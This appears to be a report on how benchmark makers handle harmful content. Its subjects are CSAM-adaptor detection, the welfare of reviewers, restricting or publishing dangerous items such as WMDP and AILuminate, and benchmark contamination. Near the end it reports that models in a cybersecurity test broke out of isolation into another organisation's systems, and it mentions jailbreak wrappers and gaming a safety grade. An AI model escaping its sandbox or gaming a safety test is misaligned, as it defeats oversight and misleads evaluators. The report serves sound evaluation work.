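Φ = (1 / mT) × Σ H(t, j)

The adaptor changes how the model processes even meaningless noise, and adaptors trained on similar pictures have similar effects. Suriyakumar says in MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that the researchers "never run the model all the way to the end". They also chose not to tailor the noise to make the differences clearer, because this might steer the model towards an illegal image and a court might treat it as an attempt to create one.

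The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic adaptors from CivitAI, a public platform, and on CSAM adaptors held by authorised organisations. The CSAM adaptors comprised 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, three widely used image generators. The method recognised all the CSAM adaptors, but it also wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors for the first two generators and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. It flagged some pornographic adaptors too, though a few of those may have been trained on abuse images.

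According to the press release carried by WebWire, the method identified CSAM adaptors with "100 percent accuracy". Recall in the test was 100%, but the samples were small. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with missing up to 15% of such adaptors in general (the 95% upper bound), and the corresponding figures for 34 and 74 are about 8% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against treating the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

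False positives would be a bigger problem for a platform. Suppose it screens 100,000 adaptors, 20 of which are illegal, and the method catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. That would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 50 for every illegal adaptor. A person could normally settle each case by looking at what the adaptor produces, but the law forbids that here. The platform would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history, or refer cases to an authorised organisation.

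The method is also narrower in scope than most safety testing. It detects whether somebody trained an adaptor directly on CSAM, but not whether an unmodified generator can produce such images, or whether two adaptors that are legal separately can do so together. The researchers leave unmodified models to future work. Gaussian probing therefore cannot yet replace prompting for a benchmark maker who wants to compare the safety of several new image generators.

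Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, published a method in July 2026 that doesn't run the model at all. An adaptor changes a layer of the model by adding a table of numbers, ΔW, to the layer's existing weights. In the simplest case

ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the change, w is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and γ is its strength. Standard linear algebra recovers w from ΔW. The researchers did this for many layers, joined the results into one long list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on it.

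The researchers had no illegal adaptors, so they used the apparent age of faces as a legal substitute. They trained 300 adaptors on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and the classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUC of 0.993. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task. The classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects such as birds and landscapes, which suggests it would raise few false alarms about ordinary uploads.

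Detecting that an adaptor was trained on children's faces is still far from detecting CSAM, since most adaptors trained on pictures of children are presumably innocent. The institute's researchers acknowledge that success with legal substitutes doesn't guarantee success with CSAM itself. Ana-Maria Creţu faced the same difficulty in her study of filtered training data, which used a child wearing glasses as its substitute. In an article published by CISPA, she calls for better substitutes so that researchers can test models for illegal capabilities ethically and legally.

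## What the work does to reviewers

Before a benchmark maker can remove a harmful item, somebody usually has to read it. That person may be one of the benchmark's authors, a student, an online worker or an employee of an outsourcing firm. These reviewers differ widely in their pay and in their freedom to refuse the work or talk about it.

### Who reads the harmful items

Authors who read their own items have the most control, since they chose the subject and can stop when they like. They also get a publication out of it. Students have less control, because the person who assigns the reading may also decide their grades. The ten students who labelled videos for Jo and Wojcieszak's MetaHarm each reviewed more than 1,900 in four months and judged roughly 1,500 of them harmful. The harm categories included clickbait as well as self-injury and sexual abuse.

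The 544 crowdworkers who labelled the same videos got $2 for each batch of 25, and the median batch took 18.37 minutes. That works out at about $6.50 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Crowdworkers often don't learn what a task contains until they open it. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a scenario assembled from real reports, in which a worker accepts a job called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages that people sent to a suicide hotline. The researchers interviewed 23 people who design such tasks and found no common standard for warnings. The designers relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and often learned that a task had hurt someone only from workers' reactions afterwards. Many thought warnings lowered data quality.

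*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) drew on sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform representatives. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings, while the designers worried that details would put people off. Some platforms offer basic tools. Prolific asks designers to declare sensitive content, and Mechanical Turk lets them limit a task to adults who have qualified for adult material.

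AI companies also hire specialists as red-teamers, who try to provoke unsafe outputs from a model. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025), companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep their findings confidential, and many content moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy protects users if a red-teamer has found a serious weakness, but it makes it harder for these workers to tell a friend or a doctor what happened at work.

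Employees of outsourcing firms usually have the least choice. They work fixed shifts, often with targets, and may fear losing their jobs if they refuse a category of material. But they may have access to a counsellor through their employer, which crowdworkers working alone at home rarely have.

### What studies of moderators have measured

Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. But *AURA* (2024) notes that there is so little data on people who review harmful content professionally that researchers have had to borrow from studies of journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives.

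*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) is one of the better surveys. It covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The high response rate matters because people hurt by the job may be the most eager to answer an open online survey. The moderators completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, scored out of 40, along with scales for well-being and secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering).

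On the CORE-10, 24.4% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and about a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population study that Spence and DeMarco cite. In another study they cite, 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress, so the moderators were worse off than students, but not drastically.

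Much higher rates have been reported. Pendse and colleagues cite a rate of 93.1% from an earlier survey of 188 moderators, whereas Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% for their group's earlier work. The higher rate may include people with mild symptoms, and the lower one is more consistent with the new survey.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But the weekly and monthly group scored only about 0.2 points higher than those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, though it looks more like a jump at daily exposure. The survey also can't show whether the exposure or the moderators' own distress came first, because it counted content that they themselves found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of it distressing.

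In an earlier study that Spence and DeMarco cite, moderators described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep, cynicism and desensitisation. Desensitisation is a problem for the benchmark as well as the reviewer, since someone who no longer reacts to insults may let them through. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a more severe case, a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This single case shows that PTSD can occur in moderators, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

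People who write provocative prompts face a somewhat different risk, because they have to imagine being the racist or the abuser. Pendse and colleagues cite red-teamers who reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They also describe an experiment in which volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew nobody was being hurt. The signs were milder when the character communicated only by text. Knowing that a chatbot has no feelings may therefore not fully protect people who spend the day abusing it.

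### What carries over to a few hundred items

A moderator may assess 700 to 2,000 possible violations a day, for months or years. Someone who spends two working weeks reading a 10,000-item benchmark with 100 harmful items sees about ten harmful items a day. Depression rates among moderators are therefore a poor guide to that reader's risk, and no published study seems to have tracked how benchmark reviewers fare.

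Short exposure can still have an immediate effect. In Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues' *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), online workers judged 32 pictures against rules modelled on Facebook's. Of these, 24 showed disturbing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. The session took about 35 minutes. Afterwards, participants were more anxious and in a worse mood. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind uninvited. In the second of two experiments, those who had seen unaltered pictures pressed the key about nine times on average.

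The instruction to watch for such memories may have prompted some of them. The researchers also did not check whether the effects lasted until the next day. Still, a benchmark reviewer who spends half an hour on violent photographs can probably expect something similar. A slur in an arithmetic problem is much milder, and these experiments didn't test text.

The number of items alone is a poor guide to how hard a review will be on the reviewer. Three hundred posts from a hate-speech collection may be harder to read than 10,000 exam questions, particularly for someone who belongs to the group under attack. But reviewers of exam questions aren't expecting harmful content, a disadvantage that Kirk and colleagues noted for unsought content in general. These reviewers are also less likely to have support, because nobody planned for them to need it.

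### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known case involved text rather than pictures. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation into Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. According to MobileSyrup's summary, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm in graphic detail. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and their labels helped build a detector for toxic text that became part of ChatGPT.

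*Time* interviewed four of about three dozen workers on the project, and all four said it had scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he said. Workers told the magazine they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and could seldom see a counsellor because of the pressure to produce.

Sama disputed much of this. It put the target at 70 passages a shift and after-tax pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said workers could have individual and group sessions with licensed therapists. OpenAI called the work a necessary step in reducing violent and sexual content. It told *Time* that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI had understood that workers could decline any task without penalty and that there would be a limit on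 their exposure.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected images for OpenAI, some of them illegal. OpenAI said it had never asked for illegal images and blamed a miscommunication.

The two sides' accounts of pay overlap, so low wages are well established. The dispute over workload is harder to settle. It matters because 250 passages a shift leaves about two minutes for each, while 70 leaves nearly eight. The evidence of harm comes from the testimony of four people. Their accounts are detailed and there is no good reason to doubt them, but nobody assessed the whole team, so the proportion of workers who suffered lasting harm is unknown.

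The protections OpenAI described in its reply are sensible, but it relied on another company to provide them. Benchmark makers who hire a contractor are in the same position, and they have to ask the reviewers whether they can really skip an item.

### What workers have reported since

Workers formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, traces the union to conditions at Sama. The Data Workers' Inquiry supports data workers who investigate their own workplaces, and has published the findings of 19 of them in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

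Complaints about the work have changed little. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, describes AI models built on the labour of underpaid Africans. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that the country's Data Labelers Association was fighting back. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers also complain of low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection.

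In a lawsuit brought by former Facebook moderators against Meta and Sama, the Kenyan psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 of the moderators and reported in 2024 that 81% had severe PTSD. A clinical assessment is stronger evidence than an interview with a journalist, but these moderators were suing and had volunteered to be assessed, and there was no comparison group, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation. It said that its contracts require outsourcing firms to provide counselling, training and health care, and that moderators can blur pictures or view them in black and white.

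Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, described new pressure on Meta in November over the mental health of moderators in Nairobi.

AI laboratories now publish some of what they expect from suppliers. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that it works only with data-work platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and requires them to follow its wellness standards for crowdworkers. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red-teaming. They add that Anthropic gave red-teamers well-being questionnaires in one project and that the participants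 felt positive about the work. The questionnaires are more useful than the promises to outsiders, who can compare the results with those from other projects.

### Which protections work

Informed consent is the usual starting point. All of MetaHarm's labellers received a form that described the risks, and they could withdraw at any time. Jo and Wojcieszak also checked regularly on the ten students' emotional state, workload and breaks. They don't describe similar check-ins for the 544 crowdworkers, who would have been much harder to reach.

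Consent lets people avoid material they know they can't cope with, but it doesn't make the material easier to bear. A 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that content warnings made people more anxious beforehand without reducing their distress afterwards. Warnings are still worth keeping, since a worker can't refuse a task without knowing what is in it.

A right to skip categories makes consent more practical. Zaghouani and colleagues report that the Kazakh speakers who wrote KZ-SafetyPrompts took breaks and could avoid subjects they found distressing. Nobody has tested how much this helps, but it is easy to offer and hard to object to. Skipping does move the work to someone else. Each subject has about 520 prompts, so if one of five writers declined to write about child exploitation, the others would have to write 130 each instead of 104. Skipping can also cost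 a crowdworker money, unless the task designer pays for skipped items.

Researchers have tested blurred and greyscale images more thoroughly, with disappointing results. In a 2019 study, professional moderators worked with normal pictures for two weeks and then with altered ones for another two. Greyscale increased their positive feelings, while blurring, which they found frustrating, reduced them. Neither changed their negative feelings. The moderators knew what the change was for, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

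In their first experiment, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to see normal, blurred or greyscale pictures. Anxiety, mood and intrusive memories were about the same in all three groups. In the second experiment, 365 people chose a format, and 70% chose normal pictures, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose altered pictures mostly believed that this had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety changed just as much, and they found their intrusive memories more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with.

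Blurring might work better when reviewers can adjust it for each picture. In another experiment, people with a slider to control the blur felt better afterwards than those who saw unblurred pictures. Altering the pictures did little damage to accuracy in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments, where participants in every group recognised more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations. But a benchmark screener may be looking for a slogan on a banner or a name on an envelope, and blurring would hide both. For text, Kirk and colleagues suggest masking harmful words, but concede that this can make them harder to judge.

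Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating people between kinds of content and making breaks compulsory, but they did not test either. Their survey gives some indirect support for limiting how often people review harmful content, since only daily exposure was associated with clearly higher distress. If that pattern is causal, a reviewer would do better to read the worst material on one day a week than a little every day, but the evidence is too weak to require this schedule. Breaks are easier to justify because they probably also help tired reviewers catch more harmful items.

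Counselling has mixed results. In the same survey, moderators who used the company's well-being service had less secondary trauma than those who did not, but no less general distress. About 61% of all the moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Nearly a third worried at least somewhat about confidentiality, and these moderators were more distressed than the others. A benchmark maker who offers counselling should therefore use a counsellor who doesn't report to the project's leader.

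Reviewers can use such services when they have paid time for them. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, studied 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, which gave them resilience training during paid working hours. Attendance was 80% to 90%, whereas the workers in the *Time* report said their targets left them little time for counselling.

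The moderators' average score for secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 in their first three months to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about one point on a similar scale. Savio and colleagues take this as a sign that the training may protect people, but the study had no control group and all the researchers worked for TaskUs. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, which would have missed anyone who had quit because of distress. Average general stress was also higher in the last survey than in the first, 15.1 against 12.0 on a 40-point scale, although different people answered the two surveys.

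### More readers or less exposure

Protections matter more as the number of readers grows. In the earlier example, a benchmark has 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Each reader catches 80% of the harmful items they see, and readers make errors independently. If the makers use a filter, it flags 90% of the harmful items and 2% of the acceptable ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful items caught | Times somebody reads a harmful item | Harmful items per hour of reading |
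|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 80 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Two people read everything | 96 | 200 | 1.2 |
| Three people read everything | 99 | 300 | 1.2 |
| One person reads flagged items | 72 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Two people read flagged items | 86 | 180 | 37.5 |

The second reader catches 16 more harmful items but adds 100 exposures, and the third adds another 100 exposures to catch only three more. That is hard to justify for mildly offensive content, but may be worthwhile if a missed item could help someone build a weapon.

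The filter reduces the reviewer's time far more than their exposure to harmful items. One person reads 288 flagged items in about two and a half hours instead of all 10,000 in 83 hours, but still sees 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Nearly a third of what they read is harmful, compared with one item in 100 without the filter. The benchmark's makers can reduce the strain by spreading the flagged items over several days or dividing them among several people.

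Benchmark makers can also cut exposure without giving up the second reader. If the first reader removes 80 of 100 harmful items and the second reads only what is left, the second sees 20 harmful items and catches 16 of them. The team finds the same 96 items with 120 exposures instead of 200. However, nobody double-checks the removals, and the makers can't calculate how much their reviewers agree. That is acceptable for exam questions, which are easy to replace, if the first reader passes doubtful cases to the second. It would not work for a hate-speech benchmark, where the makers need several judgements of every post.

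Some people on a project, such as an engineer fixing a file format, don't need to see the harmful items. Kirk and colleagues recommend that programmers build and test their software with dummy text and switch to the real data only when they have to.

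## Deciding what to remove, restrict or publish

When a second look confirms that an item is harmful, the benchmark's makers have six main options. They can delete it, rewrite it, keep it with a warning, or limit who can access it. They can also keep it private and test models on it themselves, or publish their findings without offering any way to run the test.

| Decision | Whom it protects | Coverage | Can others repeat the test? | Are scores comparable? |
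|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Everyone without an old copy | Lost | Yes | Not with scores from before the deletion |
| Rewrite | Everyone without an old copy | Mostly kept | Yes | Roughly, if the new item is equally hard |
| Keep with a warning | People who would rather not see it | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| Gated access | People who might come across it by accident, and outsiders if approval is strict | Kept | Approved users only | Yes, among those users |
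| Hold back | Everyone outside the project | Kept in the makers' own tests | Only through the makers | Yes, if the makers test every model the same way |
| Publish only results | Everyone outside the project | Kept in the findings | No | Only within the study |

Rewriting is usually best when the harmful part has nothing to do with the skill being tested, as in the worksheet problem about slaves picking oranges. Larger substitutions need a check that the benchmark still measures the same thing. For *MM-SCALE*, a benchmark of moral judgements about pictures, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) used generated pictures instead of photographs, which also avoids exposing real people. They compared the results with those for 1,000 real photographs with similar captions, and a measure of how well models ranked actions by acceptability changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

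Warnings work only if people see them before the item. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) shares about 3,000 written jokes, 6,000 memes and 1,200 videos through an online folder, and warns readers of the paper about offensive examples. Someone who is sent the folder's link may never open the paper, so makers should put the warning in the folder too. Park and colleagues say their pictures are solely for evaluation, which informs honest users but doesn't stop anyone from training on the pictures.

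Publishing only results and tools is suitable when releasing the data would hurt the people in it again. In *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online*, Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues (2025) studied adult forums on Reddit and labelled 298 posts as probable cases of sharing intimate material without consent. They offer others the code and weights of a classifier trained to find such posts. Moderators can use it without reading the posts it was trained on, but outsiders who have only the classifier can't check the labels. The researchers also reported the posts to a charity for victims and, on its advice, to the police. Deleting their own copies would not have helped the victims, because the originals were on Reddit.

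### How deletion changes a score

Harmful items are rarely spread evenly across a benchmark. Medical questions describe overdoses, criminal law deals with assaults, and history includes massacres. If the makers delete every distressing item, a "law" score may mainly measure knowledge of contracts and tax.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 physics questions and 500 medical ones, and its makers delete 300 of the medical questions. A model's overall score is

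score = (physics questions × physics accuracy + medical questions × medical accuracy) / all questions

If the deleted questions are as hard as the remaining ones, two models might score as follows:

| | Physics accuracy | Medical accuracy | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75.0% | 81.4% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Model A gains more than six points with the same answers and overtakes Model B. A hospital that chose by the overall score would now pick the model that is worse at medicine.

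The makers can correct this by publishing a score for each subject, or by weighting the subjects equally, which returns Model A's overall score to 75%. But neither remedy works if the deleted questions were harder than the rest. Suppose Model A answered 50% of the 300 deleted questions correctly and 75% of the 200 that remain. Its medical accuracy then appears to be 75% instead of 60%. Its overall score rises to 85.7%, and equal weighting lowers it only to 82.5%.

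Benchmark makers who have to delete many items from one subject should replace them with milder questions that test the same knowledge. They should also run a few models on both versions and publish the differences. If an item is too dangerous to publish, they can still use it in private to check what the public score leaves out.

### The questions WMDP left out

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It measures whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Researchers also use it to test "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge from a model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) recognised that a benchmark like this could easily become a handbook for attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous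 facts, is closely related to them, or forms one component of them.

They then removed sensitive questions in three steps:

1. Experts flagged any question that they considered sensitive, and the makers excluded each flagged question at once.
2. Two additional experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information as well as the sale of goods.

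In the first step, a single expert could veto a question. Vetoes discard many acceptable items, but here that loss was small compared with the harm that publishing one dangerous question could cause. The benchmark cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each, so the 122 biology questions that its makers removed as sensitive had cost roughly $6,000.

The makers kept the 122 questions as a private test and gave them to two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each model was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* presents this as evidence that unlearning the public material also removes the more hazardous knowledge.

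The result is encouraging, but a test of 122 questions is imprecise. A score of 64% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Both models are also from 2023, and a current model might have different gaps. Even so, few benchmark makers have checked whether the items they removed would have changed the result.

### Why AILuminate hides its official prompts

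AILuminate tests how often chatbots give unsafe answers to provocative prompts. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, one for practice and one for official grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm.

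MLCommons chose three suppliers from more than 25 candidates, after proposals and interviews, and paid them to write the prompts. The prompts had to be new, and MLCommons owns them. It analysed them for variety and coverage, and 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 for realism. That makes at most 750 prompts, about 3% of 24,000, and the volunteers' samples also included prompts in other languages. The volunteers did not screen for offensive content, since the prompts are harmful on purpose, but such a small check could easily have missed weak or ambiguous prompts.

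MLCommons lets anyone download a tenth of the practice set, or 1,200 prompts, and provides the full set on request. It keeps the official set confidential, mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. The highest grade requires that no more than 0.1% of answers be unsafe, which is 12 out of 12,000. A developer who had the official prompts could train a model to refuse all 12,000 and get the highest grade without making the model any safer.

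MLCommons also hides the details of the software that grades the answers. Otherwise, a developer could put the same software inside a chatbot and block whatever it flagged. The chatbot would get a perfect score even if the grader had missed many kinds of unsafe answer.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders must rely on MLCommons to find faulty official prompts. If 2% of the official prompts were faulty, about 240 of them would affect every grade, while the public sample would contain only about 24 similar ones. Releasing the practice set on request is a good compromise. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a researcher can learn a great deal about the official prompts by studying the practice ones.

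The official prompts are also not completely secret, because MLCommons sent them to some developers when it tested models through those companies' own online interfaces. It keeps other prompts in reserve so that it can swap them in and look for signs of overfitting.

### The case for publishing everything

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) take a much more open approach to similarly dangerous subjects in *SciHazard*. They say they have released their code and dataset so that others can repeat their evaluation of 31 AI systems. The dataset contains 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming vocabulary, and it covers 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law.

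The argument for publishing the questions is strong, because a claim that one model gives more dangerous answers than another is hard to assess if nobody else can see them. Li, Pan and colleagues made the same case for WMDP, arguing that private tests held back research into reducing misuse.

Publishing a benchmark's prompts also lets outsiders find mistakes. OR-Bench, the benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, is public, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) could examine its prompts with an AI judge. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, they report that about 20% were harmful requests that a model should refuse. The two experts who had read the hardest part of OR-Bench flagged only 2.9%. The AI judge may be too strict, but nobody outside the project could have questioned the prompts if they had been secret.

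Neuwinger and colleagues released their multilingual dataset, MSafeTemp, in October 2026. It contains about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages for training and 216,486 in 60 languages for testing. They published everything, including the harmful prompts and the "jailbreak wrappers" (text that tries to trick a model into answering), under a permissive licence. Users must accept a content warning on the hosting site, Hugging Face, before viewing the data.

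There were good reasons to publish the translated prompts. The English originals were already public, and developers working on smaller languages have little safety data of their own. One model, Olmo, gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests but answered 13.7% of the translated versions unsafely. Developers need to know about such weaknesses, although attackers can use the same data to choose which language to attack in.

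Openness is also valuable because the team could check so little by hand. Safety experts made 600 judgements in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Speakers of the other languages can now look for errors that the team could not find.

The case for restricting a release depends on what it contains. A scoring guide or the logs of a test run can help an attacker more than the questions do. SciHazard's questions are open-ended, but its scoring software writes a checklist for each one of the resources, steps and signs of success that a complete answer should include. Researchers can publish the questions and scores while keeping such checklists private.

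Benchmark developers can also divide the questions by severity. SciHazard rates each question from 1 to 5, so its developers could publish those with lower ratings and restrict the rest. But three AI models assigned the ratings by majority vote, and human experts decided only the ties and refusals. Before using the ratings to control access, the developers should have experts read every question near the cut-off, as WMDP's developers did for biology and chemistry.

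### How well gates, canary strings and hidden sets work

The weakest gate is a page where users click to accept a warning. It keeps people from coming across the data unprepared and stops simple web crawlers that cannot log in. It does little against misuse, because attackers can also accept the warning. MSafeTemp's permissive licence also allows users to repost the data, and a copy on another site may have no warning. A stricter gate, where somebody approves each applicant, keeps out more people but takes staff time and delays honest researchers. Makers who submit a dataset to a conference such as NeurIPS also have to give reviewers access.

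Access restrictions cannot control what approved users do with the data afterwards. In 2025 Ziwen Han and colleagues tested AI agents with web search on three benchmarks, including GPQA, whose users are asked to promise not to post its questions online. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies online with the answers attached.

Leakage into training data can raise scores considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained the same small model on three sets of data and compared the average scores on six benchmarks:

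| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples, plus the benchmarks repeated three times | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Adding the test questions raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half of what the researchers gained from 80 times as much clean data. An accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect, since a web crawl is unlikely to pick up whole benchmarks in such a concentrated form.

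Makers of public benchmarks often add a canary string, a piece of text that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and drop any file that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, it was almost certainly trained on such a file. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canary strings work only if developers know about them and act on them. They also fail when somebody copies the questions without the string.

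Even a well-known canary string can fail to keep benchmark questions out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has such a string, but OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses its canary string to detect leaks as well. The string appears in the public files and on every item of an unpublished set. Software searches each model's output for the exact string, then for near matches. Similarity is

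similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer text)

The string has 28 characters, so an output with one wrong character scores 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. The makers reason that if a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, the private set must have leaked. But developers can rarely rule out that a web crawl picked up a public file. A different string for the private set would solve this problem.

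Watermarking is an alternative that still works if someone removes the canary string. The benchmark's makers have a language model reword each question, slightly favouring certain words according to a secret pattern. A model trained on the reworded questions picks up some of that preference, and a statistical test can detect it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers deliberately added such questions to the training data of small models. On one benchmark, ARC-Easy, the test gave strong evidence of contamination once the added questions had raised the score by about five points. Other models scored about the same on the reworded questions as on the originals. The makers still have to check that the rewording hasn't changed any correct answers, and the method detects training on the questions but doesn't prevent it.

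Hidden test sets give better protection, but only against some kinds of leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can get answers without having the ability being tested:

- It trained on the questions themselves.
- It trained on the documents from which the makers wrote the questions.
- It trained on later reports of an outcome that it was supposed to predict.
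- It trained on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern.
- It finds the answers during the test.

Hiding the questions prevents only the first. The fourth matters for AILuminate, because a developer who obtains the full practice set gets 12,000 examples in the same style as the official prompts. MLCommons therefore forbids developers from training a model merely to refuse its hazard topics, and may exclude those who do.

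A hidden set also has to stay hidden from the model being tested. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether this gave the models access to an answer key. The safeguards were deliberately relaxed for the test, so the incident shows that isolation can fail but not how often.

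### Correcting a benchmark after release

Users will find harmful items that the benchmark's makers missed, and they need somewhere to report them. A public forum is fine for reporting a slur or a wrong answer, but a public report of a dangerous instruction or somebody's home address would show everyone where to find it. The makers should also provide a private contact address and name a person or institution that will keep reading the messages after the project ends.

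WMDP shows how useful outside reports can be. Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark* reproduces the project's public notes, which record two corrections in 2024. On 8 March, the makers fixed a fault in how they shuffled the answer choices and thanked the outsider who reported it. On 23 April, they fixed formatting errors and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that were not hazardous enough. They credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked everyone to download the data again.

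The corrected version of WMDP has 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the first. A model that answered 60% of the original 4,157 correctly could score anywhere from 54.7% on the new version, if it had got all the removed questions right, to 68.0%, if it had got them all wrong. The actual change was probably much smaller, but a reader can't compare two WMDP scores without knowing which version each researcher used.

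Every version of a benchmark should have its own number, and researchers should report that number with their scores. The makers should keep harmless old versions available so that others can repeat earlier tests. If they removed an item because it was dangerous or illegal, they should withdraw the old version and publish only the number of items removed and the general reason. Even then, anyone who has both versions can compare them and find the missing items.

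MLCommons can enforce stricter rules because it controls the official test and the AILuminate trademark. Companies must state the version with every result and label results from withdrawn versions as "obsolete". MLCommons may permanently ban a system from the benchmark for breaking its rules, even by accident. Anyone who releases a freely downloadable dataset has to rely on researchers' cooperation instead.

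Gated access has an underrated advantage, which is that a benchmark's makers can keep a list of users and write to them. Notices on a project page reach only people who come back to it. WMDP's makers also put copies on Amazon's and Google's file services, with the passwords printed beside the links. The passwords may keep automatic crawlers out, but the makers can't use them to find out who has the data. They had to update every copy themselves and hope that users would notice.

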